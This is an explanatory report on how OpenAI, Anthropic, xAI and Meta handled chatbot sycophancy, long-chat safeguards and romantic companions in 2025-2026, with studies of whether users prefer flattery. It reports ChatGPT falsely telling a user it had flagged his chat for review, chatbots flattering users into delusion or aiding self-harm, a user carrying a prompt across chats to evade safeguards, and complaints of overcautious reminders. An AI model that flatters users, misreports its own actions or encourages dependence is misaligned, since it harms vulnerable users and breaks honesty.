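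Users attached to GPT-4o also had no obvious alternative. Lai found few posts about moving to another company's chatbot, perhaps because people who saw GPT-4o as a unique companion didn't believe a rival could replace it. Even users who built their own copies remained OpenAI's customers.

The two weeks' notice probably made little difference, though it was better than none. OpenAI had given 30 days' notice of plans to retire the older voice mode and still backed down.

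The newer models' warmth may have mattered more. OpenAI said it could retire GPT-4o because its successors now offered what people had missed, so the protection survived partly because the company had made the newer models more appealing. That was a good solution if GPT-5.2 was warm without flattering people. But the release notes for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 give no sycophancy scores, so readers can't tell from them how much of GPT-4o's flattery returned with its warmth.

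The lawsuits gave OpenAI another reason to retire GPT-4o. Altman had said publicly in October that the model was harming some users, and each additional month of offering it could have made the company harder to defend in court. By February, keeping the model had become riskier and removing it would lose little revenue, so the retirement is weak evidence of how much revenue OpenAI would give up to protect users. The company had more revenue at stake in August, and its response then was mixed. It kept the less flattering default for the hundreds of millions of people who used ChatGPT for free, but gave GPT-4o back to subscribers who wanted it.

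## Break reminders and other interruptions of long chats, from August 2025

On August 4, 2025, three days before GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, OpenAI began interrupting long ChatGPT sessions to suggest a break. By October it was also passing messages from distressed users to a different model, and Anthropic was adding hidden reminders to long chats with Claude. Some users complained that the chatbots had turned cold or suspicious, and both companies adjusted their designs.

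### Why long chats are hard to make safe

A model writes each reply by continuing a text that contains the company's instructions, followed by the conversation so far. The instructions make up most of this text in a new chat but only a small part after several hundred messages, when the model is mostly continuing the earlier conversation. In October 2025, Anthropic acknowledged in *System Prompts*, a published collection of its instructions to Claude, that Claude might forget these instructions in long conversations.

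A user can change a great deal over a long chat. For nearly a month in spring 2025, ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks to believe that the world's fate was in his hands and that signals from his future self proved he couldn't die. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), he reports that they contain over a million words, more than the seven Harry Potter books combined.

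When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it had marked the chat for human review, but OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't do this. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff about the psychological harm, and they replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him. Adler also found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so a company running those tools on live conversations could have stepped in.

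Adler urged companies to make chatbots honest about their own abilities. Ten months later, in August 2026, OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

One case can't show how such conversations usually develop. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots and whose chats contained signs of delusion. The logs held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The researchers used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand.

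| What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Chatbot messages with some form of sycophancy | Over 70% |
| Chatbot messages giving the user or the chat grand significance | 37.5% |
| Chatbot messages claiming or implying feelings or consciousness | 21.2% |
| User messages showing delusional thinking | 15.5% |
| Suicidal messages after which the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested help | 56.4% |
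| Suicidal messages after which the chatbot encouraged or aided self-harm | 9.9% |

The last two rows are based on only 69 messages, which the researchers checked individually. Many participants came from a support group, so the figures come from conversations that had already gone wrong. The sycophancy figure also includes replies that restated what the user had written, which a good listener might also do.

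After either side expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot claimed to be conscious, they continued for over 50% longer. Moore and colleagues suggest that safeguards against such messages may weaken over many turns. But a person who is already attached to a chatbot will also write to it for longer, and the study can't separate the two effects.

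The median conversation had 14 messages, while the average works out to 82, so a minority of very long chats contained much of the message total. One participant asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted it into one new chat after another. A safeguard that counts the messages in a single conversation would have started from zero each time.

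### ChatGPT's break reminders

When OpenAI launched its break reminders, it didn't disclose how long a session has to last before one appears. It promised to keep adjusting the reminders so that they "feel natural and helpful", which is a different aim from getting people to stop.

OpenAI's button for marking a reminder as helpful measures only whether people like the pop-up, so a reminder that everyone liked but ignored would still score well.

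The announcement included no estimate of the effect on session length, though OpenAI could easily measure it with an A/B test. If the reminder shortened a two-hour session by two minutes, it would be about as weak as TikTok's default limit for teenagers. Outside researchers could hold long conversations from test accounts and record whether and when the reminder appears.

### Safety routing and the switch to a faster model

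In September 2025 OpenAI introduced safety routing, which sends sensitive messages to a different model from the one the user chose. A subscriber who had selected GPT-4o and wrote that she couldn't go on might get a reply from a newer model. ChatGPT would tell her which model was active if she asked.

At first OpenAI sent these messages to its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. On October 3 it began sending them to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model. OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress better, and that the model now handled such conversations as well as the slower ones. Someone in distress benefits from a quick answer, so this looks like a sound correction if OpenAI's claim is right. OpenAI had evidence that GPT-5 Instant had improved, but its release note included no scores comparing it with the reasoning models.

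Routing also reduced a risk that OpenAI had created in August by giving GPT-4o back to subscribers. Subscribers could still use GPT-4o for most purposes, but a different model would answer when GPT-4o was most likely to fail them. This was bound to annoy people who had paid to choose their model. In a comment on an essay about Claude's reminders, one reader attacked OpenAI's "forced routing" and wrote that a company could refuse illegal requests but had no right to "pathologize" a user over a word it disliked.

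Notifying users at the moment of the switch would have answered the complaint about secrecy without weakening the protection. OpenAI left the routing in place when it made its October change, the same month Turley was warning staff about competitive pressure. So the company was willing to keep at least one unpopular safeguard while trying to grow.

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI broadened the Model Spec's guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusion and mania. Under the new guidance, the model should acknowledge a person's feelings without reinforcing a false belief. In March 2026, OpenAI updated its everyday model to remove "unnecessary dead ends, caveats" and other phrasing that interrupted conversations, and said the change reflected user feedback. Caveats can protect users as well as annoy them, and OpenAI didn't specify which ones it had removed.

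### Anthropic's hidden reminder

Anthropic reminded the model instead of the user. When a Claude chat became long, the company added instructions for Claude to the end of the user's latest message. The user wasn't supposed to see them. Anthropic says it sends Claude such reminders when an automatic classifier flags a message or "some other condition" is met.

The reminder told Claude not to open with praise, to assess theories critically, to watch for signs of mania or psychosis, and to interrupt roleplay if the user seemed confused about what was real. These instructions were well suited to someone in Brooks's position but a poor fit for a novelist who had sent two hundred messages about a villain.

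Fitzgerald, in *The Long Conversation Problem*, complained that Claude suddenly turned from a collaborator into a critic. Some users could read the reminder in the reasoning that Claude displays before an answer. *The Long Conversation Problem* compared reading it to overhearing a restaurant manager order a waiter to stop being friendly to a customer who has stayed too long. One user said every long chat had turned into a discussion of the reminders, which made Claude unusable for extended work. Fitzgerald predicted that such users would leave for competitors, but gave no figures.

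Fitzgerald wanted Anthropic to build its safeguards into the model and hide them. The reader who objected to OpenAI's routing replied that hiding a safeguard didn't make it ethical. Their disagreement suggests that neither showing nor hiding an intervention will satisfy everyone, and that a false accusation of mental illness will offend people either way.

A complaint on the website Codependent AI shows how hard it can be to tell whether a reminder was a false alarm. The site's co-founder, Mary Vale, has a companion that runs on Claude. In September 2025, she was talking to it at three in the morning "in a vulnerable state" when Claude dropped the character, suggested that her bond with it might be a delusion and recommended professional help. She found this harmful and patronising, but the reminder was also meant to protect people in situations like hers. The next morning she explained the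 relationship and Claude resumed the role, so she was able to override the safeguard by arguing with it.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic softened its instructions but kept the reminder in use until at least June 2026. Its published system messages mention the reminder but omit its full text, so they show only how the surrounding instructions changed. Codependent AI wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic had toned down the reminder itself after a petition in late 2025, but based this on second-hand reports.

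| Date of system message | Relevant instructions |
|---|---|
| October 15, 2025 | Watch for "escalating detachment from reality" and raise concerns without sugar-coating them |
| November 19, 2025 | Show consistent care, and don't treat reasonable disagreement as detachment from reality |
| January 18, 2026 | The reminder helps Claude remember its instructions in long chats |
| April 16, 2026 | The reminder remains, and Claude shouldn't ask a user who wants to leave to stay |
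| June 9, 2026 | The reminder remains; Claude shouldn't diagnose users or encourage them to keep talking |
| By September 2, 2026 | The rule against encouraging people to keep talking is gone |

The first two versions are for the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so they give the cleanest comparison. The November wording corrected an obvious source of false alarms, since a person who disputes Claude's view of a physics theory may be wrong without being ill. Anthropic also dropped a sentence telling Claude never to produce content against a person's best interests, even on request, which gave users more freedom but somewhat less protection.

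The June rule against diagnosis addressed another complaint narrowly. Claude could still voice concern and suggest seeing a doctor, but it couldn't tell someone they had depression unless they had mentioned it first. The instructions, given in English on Anthropic's Russian documentation page *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), also allow Claude to acknowledge a person's emotions without endorsing false beliefs, much as the Model Spec does.

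No published explanation for these changes mentioned rivals. The changes correspond closely to the complaints and, apart from dropping the sentence about best interests, leave the main protection in place. Better design is a simpler explanation for them than competition.

### Bedtime advice and ended conversations

Claude also interrupted users in a way Anthropic apparently hadn't planned. *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, May 2026) reported that hundreds of Reddit users said Claude had urged them to rest, sometimes repeatedly. Some found this thoughtful, but others were annoyed, including one who often got the advice at 8:30 in the morning.

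Sam McAllister of Anthropic called the habit "a bit of a character tic" that the company hoped to fix in future models. Outside experts suggested that Claude was repeating a pattern from its training data or wrapping up because the conversation was nearing the limit of what it could process. If Anthropic removes the habit, some users will lose a nudge they liked, but it wasn't a deliberate wellbeing feature. An app is a better place for a bedtime reminder because it can time a session accurately, while the model has to guess.

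In August 2025, Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), Claude should do so only when a user asks, or as a last resort after repeated attempts to redirect a user who is abusive or keeps seeking harmful material. After Claude ends a chat, the user can't send more messages in it, but can immediately start another or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

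Anthropic built Claude's ability to end chats mainly to protect the model, in case Claude has welfare that matters morally. It instructed Claude not to end a chat when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The feature therefore offers little to people like those in the study by Moore and colleagues, and it falls outside the definition of a wellbeing feature. An article in Lawfare also criticized it as a protection for the model, arguing that Anthropic might have accidentally given Claude a way to end its life, depending on whether "Claude" means the model or the instance in a single conversation.

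In June 2026, Anthropic's system message told Claude to give one warning before ending an abusive chat. The published instructions for the successor model, Claude Fable 5.1, no longer mentioned ending conversations. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked the model about this. Its reply described several attempts at redirection followed by a warning, and attributed this procedure to instructions that Anthropic doesn't publish. A model's account of its own instructions can be wrong, but this one suggests that a rule can disappear from the public text and remain in the product.

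### The deleted rule on reliance

That possibility makes the most suspicious change in Claude's instructions harder to interpret. In June, the instructions included a paragraph in which Anthropic told Claude that the company didn't want to foster over-reliance or encourage continued engagement. Anthropic also told Claude never to ask a person to keep talking or thank someone merely for reaching out. Less than three months later, Anthropic had removed the paragraph from the published instructions for Fable 5.1.

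Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, offered two guesses about the reason. The more charitable one was that the rule had made Claude end conversations too abruptly, and the other was that it had reduced use and retention. Breunig had no evidence for either. Anthropic may also have trained the behaviour into the new model, which would have made the written rule unnecessary.

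If abrupt endings were the problem, Anthropic could have cut the ban on repeating that Claude was willing to talk and kept the ban on asking people to stay. Deleting the whole paragraph was more than it needed to do. But the same update added a rule against telling people that self-harm works or helps them, so Anthropic wasn't loosening every protection. Researchers could test what changed by having simulated users confide in both versions and counting how often each invites them to continue. Until someone does, the deletion is a possible case of competitive erosion with no direct evidence of motive.

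Companies were competing for these users by then. Codependent AI reported that in February 2026, people who had lost GPT-4o brought their companions to Claude, but it gave no numbers. The instructions Anthropic published four months later included a rule against encouraging reliance, which suggests that the company wasn't trying to attract these users.

### False alarms and missed cases

Even an accurate detector of delusions will interrupt many people who are well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 100,000 long chats involve a delusion. A detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the others will interrupt 90 chats that involve a delusion and 1,998 that don't. A reminder based on length alone would reach all 100 but also interrupt the other 99,900.

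A better detector might wrongly flag only 500 people and still find the 90, while a weaker one might also flag 500 but find only 40. Complaints from people who were well would fall by about the same amount either way, so a company needs to count the people its detector misses to know whether it has corrected or weakened a safeguard. Neither OpenAI's notes on its reminders and routing nor Anthropic's published instructions include such a count.

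Suicidal or violent messages are hard to detect even among people known to have been in crisis. Moore and colleagues checked their language model's labels by hand and found that it was right about 69 of the 81 messages it had marked as suicidal and 82 of the 133 it had marked as violent. In the general population, where such messages are much rarer, a larger share of the flags would be wrong.

Their study also includes conversations with GPT-5, and these still contained sycophancy and delusions. OpenAI launched GPT-5 after introducing break reminders, so the reminders didn't prevent every such conversation. The study can't show how many they did prevent, because anyone who took a break and recovered would have had little reason to volunteer.

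Many participants had repeated crises, so the researchers doubted that a helpline number is enough for everyone. They suggest exploring a system in which crisis responders read flagged chats and join the conversation. With the first detector in the example, responders would read about 23 private conversations for each person they found in trouble.

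## Romantic and sexual chat at xAI, Meta and OpenAI, July 2025 to March 2026

In July 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, released a companion chatbot that rewarded users for continuing to chat. xAI's main chatbot, Grok, was far behind ChatGPT in the app stores. A few weeks later, OpenAI began suggesting breaks to ChatGPT users. Over the following months, Meta's rules for romantic chat became public, and OpenAI promised, delayed and then shelved an erotic version of ChatGPT.

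### Ani's affection score

The companion, Ani, is a 22-year-old cartoon woman who flirts by voice or text. Ani works like a game, according to Conger's New York Times report *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*. Users earn points for having long conversations, sharing their hopes and remembering earlier topics. Higher levels unlock more sexual content, including the option to strip Ani down to lingerie.

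Analytics Insight's online guide, *How to Talk with Ani Using Grok Companion Mode*, gives the score a range of −10 to +15. According to the guide, a friendly or curious exchange can add one to six points, and explicit chat opens at higher levels, such as level 5. xAI didn't publish the guide, so the numbers may be wrong, but Conger describes the same basic design.

Suppose Ani's explicit chat unlocks at 15 points and each friendly message earns three (these numbers are invented). After four messages the user has 12 points, and if he stops he gives up a reward one message away. He also learns which messages earn points. Chai used its reward signal to choose the chatbot's replies, whereas xAI uses Ani's score to influence what the user does.

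A score with a maximum stops motivating users once they reach it, but xAI had other ways to bring them back. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) found that users unlocked clothing for Grok's companions by keeping up "streaks" of regular use, so they could lose their progress by missing a day. The app also sent notifications inviting them to resume sexual scenes. When a tester asked to talk "all night", the companion agreed immediately. The testers used accounts for teenagers aged 13 to 17, and found that the app accepted any age they entered and the website didn't request one.

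xAI's instructions to Ani leave little doubt about what the company wanted. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was revealing them. The Washington Post later verified them, according to Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*. xAI told Ani to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS". It told another companion to leave people "wanting more right now". When De Freitas and colleagues found companion apps guilt-tripping users who said goodbye, they couldn't tell whether the companies had intended it. xAI had written possessiveness into the product.

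Carlos, a user who spoke to Conger, had been chatting with Ani four or five times a day. When he said he was married and wanted to stop the sexual conversations, Ani swore at him and expressed jealousy. Another user, Vivian, talked to Valentine, xAI's male companion, every day, sometimes for hours. She said Valentine had made her happier and more creative, and that she had started writing poetry again.

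### xAI's push for users

xAI originally advised staff on several teams to skip sexual material when reviewing Grok's conversations, so that the model wouldn't learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025 it had changed this practice, and one team regularly trained Grok on explicit conversations. Siddiqui and colleagues report that Musk was pressing at the time to make Grok more popular. In meeting after meeting he promoted a new measure, "user active seconds", which records how long people spend talking to the chatbot.

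This comes closer to competitive erosion than anything OpenAI did with GPT-4o. xAI was behind its rivals and loosened a limit while Musk was demanding more use, and Grok's low app-store ranking bothered him. But the account relies heavily on former employees, some of them anonymous, and nobody says in any published message that xAI needed sexual companions to catch up. Musk also enjoys provocation and had marketed Grok as edgier than other chatbots, so he might have approved Ani even if Grok had been ahead.

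It is unclear how many users Ani attracted. Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January 2026 than in the same days of December. But by then people were using Grok to make sexualised images of real women, and the publicity about those images could explain the rise without Ani.

### Meta's rules for romantic chat

Meta released its AI companions in early 2024, long before Ani. In August 2025, Reuters obtained and reported on Meta's internal "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a story Global News carried as *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*. The rules, more than 200 pages long, told staff and contractors what to accept when building and training chatbots. They allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", though not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

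Meta removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them erroneous and inconsistent with company policy. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. It is hard to see how they all missed passages about children and sex, even in a document that long.

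Meta declined to release the revised rules, so outsiders couldn't check what had replaced the deleted passages. Senator Josh Hawley demanded every draft and final version of the policies by September 19. In his letter, *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), he also asked who had approved them and how long they had been in effect.

A lawsuit by New Mexico made internal Meta messages public in January 2026. *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a Reuters report carried by DZRH News, describes a dispute two years earlier. Meta's head of child safety policy objected to letting adults create romantic companions that were under 18. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual chat might become teenagers' main use of the companions and asked whether Meta wanted to be known for that.

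According to a summary of a February 2024 meeting, Zuckerberg wanted to emphasise "choice and non-censorship" and be less restrictive than staff had proposed. He also wanted to block explicit chat for at least younger teenagers, and to stop adults from having romances with underage characters. The following month, employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls for the chatbots. The filing contains no messages written by Zuckerberg, and Meta accused New Mexico of cherry-picking.

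The reported messages mention choice but not rivals, so they are better evidence of a belief in fewer restrictions than of competition weakening user protections. But that belief doesn't explain why Meta would reject parental controls, which would have given families more choice. In January 2026, five months after the Reuters report, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI companions until it had built a new version.

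### Meta's chatbots that write first

Meta was also testing companions that message users unprompted. In July 2025, BusinessGhana's *Meta has found another way to keep you engaged*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, gave an example from leaked guidelines in which a film-loving character hopes the user is having "a harmonious day" and offers suggestions for movie night. According to Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, the project's stated aim was to "improve re-engagement and user retention".

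Meta allowed a chatbot to send these messages only within 14 days of a conversation the user had started, and only if the user had sent at least five messages in that time. If the user ignored the first follow-up, the chatbot had to stop. These limits protect people who have lost interest, but they do little for someone who is already dependent, because she will probably answer, and sending five messages takes only a few minutes.

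Meta's competitors Character.AI and Replika let their chatbots start conversations before Meta did. But Meta's only stated aim was retention, and it had wanted people to return to its apps long before it had chatbots.

### OpenAI's promise of an adult mode

OpenAI had considered allowing erotica before Ani existed. Michigan Public (2024) reported in May that the company was exploring whether it could responsibly permit such content "in age-appropriate contexts". Joanne Jang, who helped write the Model Spec, said that people should have as much control as the law and other people's rights allowed. xAI therefore can't have given OpenAI the idea, though it may have affected the timing.

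In mid-October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for verified adults from December. According to The American Bazaar, he wrote that OpenAI had made the chatbot "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. He said it could now follow the principle of treating "adult users like adults". Fortune (2025) reported that when critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to the age limits on R-rated films.

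The announcement surprised Altman's staff. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises an investigation by The Wall Street Journal, says he made it hours after OpenAI introduced a council of outside experts on wellbeing and AI. He also suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue. The argument for freedom may still have been sincere, since Jang had made a similar one in May 2024. But Altman announced the change in the same month that Turley set a target of 5% more daily users, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to act on it then.

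The investor Mark Cuban predicted that erotica would drive customers away because parents wouldn't trust the age checks and would "push their kids to every other LLM". If he was right, a company could gain users by keeping a protection that its competitor had dropped.

### Microsoft's refusal

Microsoft took the opposite position a week after Altman's announcement. Asked about simulated erotica, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, said, "That's just not a service we're going to provide." He called the move towards sexual chatbots "very dangerous" and said other companies would build them (Rogelberg, 2025). Windows Central's *Microsoft's AI boss Mustafa Suleyman says "we will never build"* quotes him as ruling out a "sex robot" altogether.

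Suleyman was describing the same problem as the earlier example of two companies. Microsoft can keep erotica out of its own chatbot, Copilot, but anyone who wants it can go elsewhere. Microsoft also had relatively little to lose by refusing. It sells Copilot as part of Windows and its Edge browser, where erotica would embarrass many customers, and it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, so it stood to gain if ChatGPT's adult mode succeeded. Still, Suleyman publicly committed Microsoft to a limit just as two competitors were loosening theirs.

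### Warnings and delays

OpenAI missed its December date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In January it briefed the wellbeing council, whose eight members all objected. They warned that minors would find ways to access erotica and that it could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. One member mentioned users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company told the council it intended to go ahead anyway.

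Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy, also raised concerns, and OpenAI dismissed her soon afterwards. TechRadar reported that the company attributed her departure to an allegation of discrimination, which she called "absolutely false", and said her objections played no part.

OpenAI narrowed its plan for adult mode. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* says the feature would have produced only text, which a spokesperson described as smut rather than pornography. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues* reports that OpenAI was also training its models to discourage exclusive emotional dependence and encourage real-life relationships.

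To keep children out, OpenAI relied on a system that estimates a user's age, but at one point the system classified about 12% of minors as adults. Roughly 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week, so that error rate would have admitted about 12 million of them. Even a rate of 1% would have admitted about a million. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof.

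Another problem was that OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers found it hard to reverse this reliably. When they trained the models on data that included sexual material, the models also wrote scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

At the start of March, OpenAI postponed the launch of adult mode again to focus on work that mattered to more users, but said the feature was still coming. On March 25, the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), OpenAI said it would first study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment.

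### Adult choice and emotional dependence

One argument for adult mode is that adults can already buy erotic novels and watch explicit films, and a written scene between imaginary adults needn't harm anyone else. A ban meant to protect a minority also restricts everyone else, including novelists and people who find sexual conversation with a chatbot helpful. Alex Cardinell, the founder of the companion app Nomi AI, told Conger that many of his users were divorced or widowed. He argued that a chatbot was a safer way to explore desire than meeting someone, because a user could withdraw consent by closing the app. Cardinell profits from such conversations, but Vivian's account suggests that some people benefit from them.

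Refusing to offer erotica also sends people to other chatbots. They can open Grok, for example, and talk to a companion instructed to be jealous. If OpenAI could have offered erotica with better safeguards, its refusal may leave some adults worse off.

The strongest argument against adult mode is that people can become dependent on a chatbot more easily than on a film, because it replies to them, can remember details of their lives, and is available at any hour. OpenAI's staff worried about compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content and the loss of real relationships. In the chat logs studied by Moore and colleagues, conversations lasted more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Someone who freely starts using a chatbot this way may later find it hard to stop, and Cardinell's advice to close the app is least useful to that person.

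These arguments conflict more over companionship than over erotica. There is a strong case for letting an adult request a single love scene, which is close to a page of a novel. That case doesn't extend to a character that keeps score, sends notifications and objects when the user wants to stop. OpenAI's plan to discourage exclusive dependence suggests that the company saw the difference, but it had published no evidence that it could provide sexual chat without encouraging attachment. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) noted the lack of hard data on the effects, which is a good reason to research them before launch.

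### What stopped adult mode

OpenAI heard the advisers' unanimous objection to erotica in January and was still planning to launch in early March, so the objection alone doesn't explain the final decision to stop. The technical failures explain the delays better than they explain that decision, because OpenAI could have kept working on its filters or required identity documents from anyone who wanted erotica. It was also already defending its age estimates as good enough.

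Investors probably mattered more. Two people familiar with the discussions told the Financial Times that some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* says investors' criticism and staff resistance were reportedly decisive. TechSpot connects investors' worries to the scandal over Grok's images, which had led to bans in some regions and threats of legal action against xAI. OpenAI was already facing at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths.

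OpenAI was also turning towards business customers. It shut down Sora, its video app, in the same week, and investors were more interested in combining ChatGPT with coding tools in a "super app" for work. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pauses ChatGPT erotic mode "indefinitely"* (2026) described the pause as part of a shift to core products as competition from Anthropic and Google grew.

The most likely explanation is that advisers and staff identified the dangers, technical failures delayed the launch until after the Grok scandal, and the shift to business customers made erotica look like a poor use of engineers' time. If so, competition helped keep a protection in place. In October, OpenAI hoped erotica would bring growth, but by March it was competing for business customers, and an erotic chatbot would have made them harder to win.

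OpenAI could still return to adult mode, because it promised research before a decision and didn't rule the feature out. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotica.

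## Whether users and markets reward flattery: studies of 2025 and 2026

The earlier example of two companies assumed that a company with a firm limit on flattery would lose users to a rival without one. Researchers tested whether people prefer flattery several times in 2025 and 2026, and their results seem to conflict. Much of the conflict arises because they compared the flattering chatbot with different alternatives.

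### Support or condemnation

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 models approved of something a user had done or planned to do. The prompts were ordinary requests for advice, statements about harmful acts such as faking a signature, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had decided in every case that the poster was in the wrong.

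The models sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit cases and approved of 47% of the harmful acts. On ordinary advice, human advisers approved 39% of the time, and the gap between models and people was 48%. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirms users 49% more often than people do, appears to be the average of these three results. The Reddit cases included only posts that readers had condemned, so the human rate there was zero, which makes the Reddit gap as wide as it can be. The headline figure is therefore probably a gap in percentage points, since a percentage increase can't be calculated from zero.

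The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in one of four quarrels and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The table shows how ratings differed between people who got the flattering chatbot and those who got the critical one.

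| What participants rated | Imagined quarrel (first experiment) | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the reply | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% apologised or admitted fault after the critical reply, compared with 50% after the flattering one. Cheng and colleagues conclude that companies have little incentive to reduce flattery, because it attracts users as well as causing harm.

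The figures on reuse are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they seem. They compare average scores on a seven-point scale, so 13% doesn't mean that 13% more people would come back. The critical chatbot was also an unattractive alternative that no company is likely to sell. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote that they had instructed it to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval.

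### Adding flattery to an already flattering chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann asked about 1,500 Americans to make ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30. The decisions included dividing $3 with a stranger, estimating a tax bill and choosing how much to invest. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or talked for up to four minutes to one of two chatbots. One was a standard chatbot, and the other had an extra instruction to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

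The standard chatbot was already flattering, as 62% of the arguments it raised, on average, supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more flattering version. After each chat, participants rated the chatbot and chose whether to use the same one again. The choice took effect for a random 1% of participants, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly.

People liked the more flattering chatbot slightly less. They rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, from a base of about 65%. The last difference is only weakly significant. Offering a better model would have helped a company win these users more than changing the level of flattery, since participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than the older GPT-4o.

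The extra flattery also made the advice less helpful. After talking to the standard chatbot, people who had leaned in opposite directions made more similar choices, by 0.22 standard deviations. It flattered them, but it also raised points they had missed. The more flattering version didn't clearly move their choices closer together or further apart. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected the standard chatbot to push people further apart.

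### A neutral alternative

Neither experiment tested the choice companies face between flattering users as much as chatbots do now and being more neutral. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They had 500 Americans briefly discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots. One supported the user's view, one stayed impartial and one challenged the user. Asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% of participants chose the one that supported their view, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

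Most people chose a chatbot that flattered them, but 45% chose one that didn't. Suppose people choose a company on this basis alone, companies offering the same style share their users equally, and anyone who wanted to be challenged would accept a neutral chatbot. If two companies both flatter, each has half the market, and one that stops falls to about 45%. If three companies all flatter, each has a third, and one that stops rises to about 45%. In a crowded market, then, a company could gain users by flattering less. Real users also care about price and quality, but the calculation shows that companies don't all have to flatter just because most people prefer it.

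| Study | What the flattering chatbot competed with | Subject | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | A chatbot that condemned the user's conduct | Quarrels | The flattering chatbot |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A neutral chatbot and a challenging one | Personal problems | The flattering chatbot, by a small majority |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | A standard chatbot that already flattered | Mostly economic decisions | The standard chatbot, slightly |

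All three results would make sense if people like some flattery but tire of too much. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that today's models may already flatter users about as much as users like. If so, competition would discourage a company from cutting flattery sharply, but it wouldn't push flattery ever higher. However, in OpenAI's A/B tests, users returned more often to HH, a version that many people soon ridiculed, which is a reason for caution about this conclusion.

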